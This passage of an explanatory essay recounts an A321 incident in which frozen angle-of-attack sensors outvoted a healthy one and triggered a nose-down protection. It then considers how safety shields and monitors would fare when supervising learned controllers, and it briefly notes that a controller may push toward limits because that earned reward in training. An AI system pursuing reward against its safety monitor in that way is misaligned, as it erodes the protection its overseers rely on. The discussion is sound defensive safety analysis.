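The aircraft has three sensors for the angle of attack. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall, so a protection in the flight computers lowers the nose before that happens. About eight minutes after take-off, two sensors froze at nearly the same reading, about 4.5 degrees. The computers normally use these two and reject a sensor only if it differs too much from the average of all three. The frozen sensors agreed with each other, and the computers eventually rejected the healthy one.

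For several minutes nothing happened. But the angle at which the protection acts falls as the aircraft flies faster relative to the speed of sound. That threshold had dropped to 4.2 degrees when the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot near 31,000 feet. The computers registered the aircraft as 0.3 degrees above the threshold and pushed the nose down.

The co-pilot pulled the stick as much as three-quarters of the way back, but the descent reached 4,000 feet per minute. The captain then pulled fully back, levelled off at about 27,000 feet, and had to keep pulling for most of the next hour to stay level. On advice from technicians on the ground, the crew finally switched off one of the air data units, which disabled the protection, and they landed safely.

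EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) warned that in the worst case even pulling the stick fully back could not stop such a nose-down command. It required airlines to replace the affected sensor types and kept an emergency procedure for the crew.

The protection responded as designed to the angle it received. Lowering the nose guards against a stall but uses up altitude, which was plentiful at 31,000 feet but would not have been soon after take-off. A rule against acting on failed equipment, like the one for Auto GCAS, helps only if the monitor detects the failure, and here the monitor rejected the wrong sensor. A reviewer should therefore freeze two sensors at the same plausible value and then change the speed, because a brief test at constant speed would not have revealed the fault. The crew also needs a quick way to disable a faulty protection, and these pilots found no suitable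 procedure in their handbook.

### What these records can show about learned controllers

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. It supervises a trained pilot who wants to avoid the ground. Auto GCAS's record is good evidence that a fixed backup manoeuvre with a carefully tested trigger can work for years on real aircraft, but much weaker evidence about a shield that supervises a neural network as it learns.

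Waiting until the last moment to intervene makes sense with a human pilot, because one who has not pulled up by then is probably unconscious or disoriented, and taking over is unlikely to interfere with anything intended. A learned controller may head for a limit because doing so earned reward in training, so its failure to turn away is not evidence of a malfunction. Pilots may also switch off a shield that annoys them, but a learned controller cannot do so unless its designers give it that ability, so there is less reason to rank "do not interfere" above preventing a collision.

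A learned controller may also need the shield far more often. Suppose a shield fails in 1 of every 1,000 interventions. Over 12 interventions, the chance of at least one failure is about 1.2 percent. A controller that relies on the shield could trigger 1,000 interventions in a day, which would raise the chance to 63 percent. Such a controller may also keep returning to states where the shield is likely to fail. The failures would then not be independent, and an average failure rate would be a poor guide to the risk.

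The A321 incident applies more directly to learned controllers, because the sensors and the protection were at fault, not the pilots. A shield behind a neural network would make the same mistake with the same readings. The pilots noticed that the aircraft was not responding properly and asked for help. A learned controller can ask for help only if its designers give it a way to, so someone has to decide before deployment who may disable the shield and what will control the system afterwards.
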